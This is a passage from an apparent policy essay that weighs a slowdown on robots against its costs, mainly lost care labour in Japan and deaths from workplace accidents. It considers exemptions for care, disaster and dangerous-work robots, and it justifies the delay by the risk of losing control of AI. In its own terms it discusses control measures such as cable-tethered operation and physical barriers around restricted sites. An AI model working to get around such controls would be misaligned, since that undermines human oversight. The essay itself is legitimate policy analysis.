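| Full-time workers' labor lost per year of delay | 60,000 | 600,000 |
| Labor lost over five years, in worker-years | 300,000 | 3 million |
| Value at today's care wages | 1.1 trillion yen | 11 trillion yen |
| People that labor could care for each year | 260,000 | 2.6 million |

The last row uses the 2022 ratio of about 4.3 people with certified care needs per full-time worker. Even the high case amounts to a modest sum, about 0.4% of Japan's economic output in each of the five years. If a robot that replaced a full-time worker cost AIREC's 10 million yen and lasted five years, buying it would use up more than half the saving.

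If there is nobody to hire, families do the work, so valuing the loss at wages understates it. More than 100,000 Japanese employees already quit their jobs each year to look after relatives, 鞠川阳子 writes, and in 37% of households that care for someone at home, both the carer and the person receiving care are 75 or older. In the high case, a delay would add to that burden for hundreds of thousands of families. If robots turned out not to work by the late 2030s, families would lose almost nothing from the delay.

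The type of restriction matters as much as its length. Plan A's ceiling of roughly 230 million robots worldwide would leave ample room for the few hundred thousand in the high case, but its $200,000 permits would be an obstacle. A Japanese care worker earns about $24,000 a year, so a robot working 7,000 hours a year at human pace would save about $85,000 in wages. Subtracting $20,000 a year for power and repairs and $10,000 a year for a $30,000 robot leaves $55,000, less than the $67,000 annual cost of a three-year permit. Nursing homes would therefore need their own, cheaper class of permit.

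### Would exemptions swallow the rule?

The natural remedy is to exempt the uses people need most, but each exemption carries a different risk.

Care robots would be numerous, dexterous enough for some factory work, and often kept in private homes, where inspectors couldn't easily check them. But their exempt work would be far from any power plant or chip factory, so an exemption tied to a registered address would do little to undermine the slowdown as long as people obeyed it.

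Disaster response needs fewer but more capable machines. After the 2011 earthquake, remotely controlled robots entered the damaged Fukushima reactor buildings, where radiation was too strong for people to stay long. A robot built to restore power after an earthquake could also keep a power station running without people. A government could own a few thousand of these machines, lock them away between emergencies and release them only when several officials agreed. The exemption from limits on robots would stay small because a fixed number is easy to write into law.

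An exemption for dangerous work is the one most likely to defeat the policy. High-voltage switchgear kills electricians, and chip factories use toxic and explosive gases, so the exemption would cover much of the work that keeps AI running. A safer rule would allow robots in dangerous places only if a person on site controls them through a cable, not over a network. The worker would be out of danger, and the machine would still stop if that person refused to operate it. West Japan Railway has used a somewhat similar machine since 2024. Its humanoid upper body is mounted on a crane truck and repairs overhead lines while an operator steers it from the cab.

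Exemptions could spread to most of the fields where Japan plans to use robots. The country's *AIロボティクス戦略* (2026) lists 18 fields for its planned 10 million robots. Medicine, care and disaster response would qualify immediately. Construction, building, shipbuilding, infrastructure maintenance, farming, forestry, waste disposal, security, policing and defense could qualify on the grounds that the work is dangerous. If all 13 were exempt, the restrictions would cover only factories, logistics, shops, hotels and food.

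The strategy also describes how data from robots in real workplaces would improve the AI, leading to better, cheaper robots that would then move into other fields. The government also plans to support mass production of motors and reducers. An exemption for care robots could therefore fund the factories and software that later automate other fields.

A general cap with exemptions would therefore probably become weak. If governments instead restricted robots only in fabs, power plants, large data centers and robot factories, nursing homes would need no exemption, and Japan would lose very little care. But millions of capable robots would exist outside the restricted sites, and those sites would need physical barriers strong enough to keep them out.

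### Lives lost to delay

People who oppose a slowdown can point to deaths that robots might prevent. The International Labour Organization estimates that accidents at work kill about 330,000 people a year. If capable robots could prevent a tenth of these deaths, a five-year delay would result in 165,000 deaths that robots could have prevented, not counting deaths from infected bed sores or unnoticed falls. An 85-year-old in Japan can expect to live another six to eight years, so a five-year delay would take up most of the time that many people who need care have left.

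The 165,000 lives lost to the delay equal about 0.002% of the world's population. If losing control of AI would kill everyone, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered that risk by more than about 0.002 percentage points. Justifying the economic cost takes a larger reduction in risk. In Sytsma's model, getting self-multiplying AI agents a year sooner is typically worth about 60% of a year's output, or roughly $18 trillion for the United States. With American lives valued at a total of $3.4 quadrillion, as in the earlier tax example, a year's delay is worth that cost if it lowers the risk of everyone's death by about half a percentage point. Sytsma likewise finds that fairly conservative valuations of safety could justify staying in Tool World until 2045. Delaying only robots should cost less than delaying all AI agents, but it would also reduce the risk less.

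This argument is weakest on whether the delay would lower the risk at all. Deaths from accidents and neglect are already happening, while the benefit depends on other countries joining, on AI not gaining power through software alone, and on researchers using the time well. If there is a one-in-ten chance that all three conditions hold, the delay has to remove five percentage points of risk when it succeeds to be worthwhile. Someone who accepts Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of extinction could still support the delay on those terms, but someone who puts the chance at 1% could not, because there would be less than five points of risk to remove.

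The two sides also disagree about who should bear the burden of delay. A general delay would fall heavily on old people and their carers, while everyone would share the added safety. A government that chose a general delay could compensate them. Raising Japanese care workers' pay to the general average would cost about 1.6 trillion yen a year at 2022 staffing, less than the 2.2 trillion yen of labor lost each year in the high case. Higher pay might also persuade some of the surplus office workers to take care jobs.
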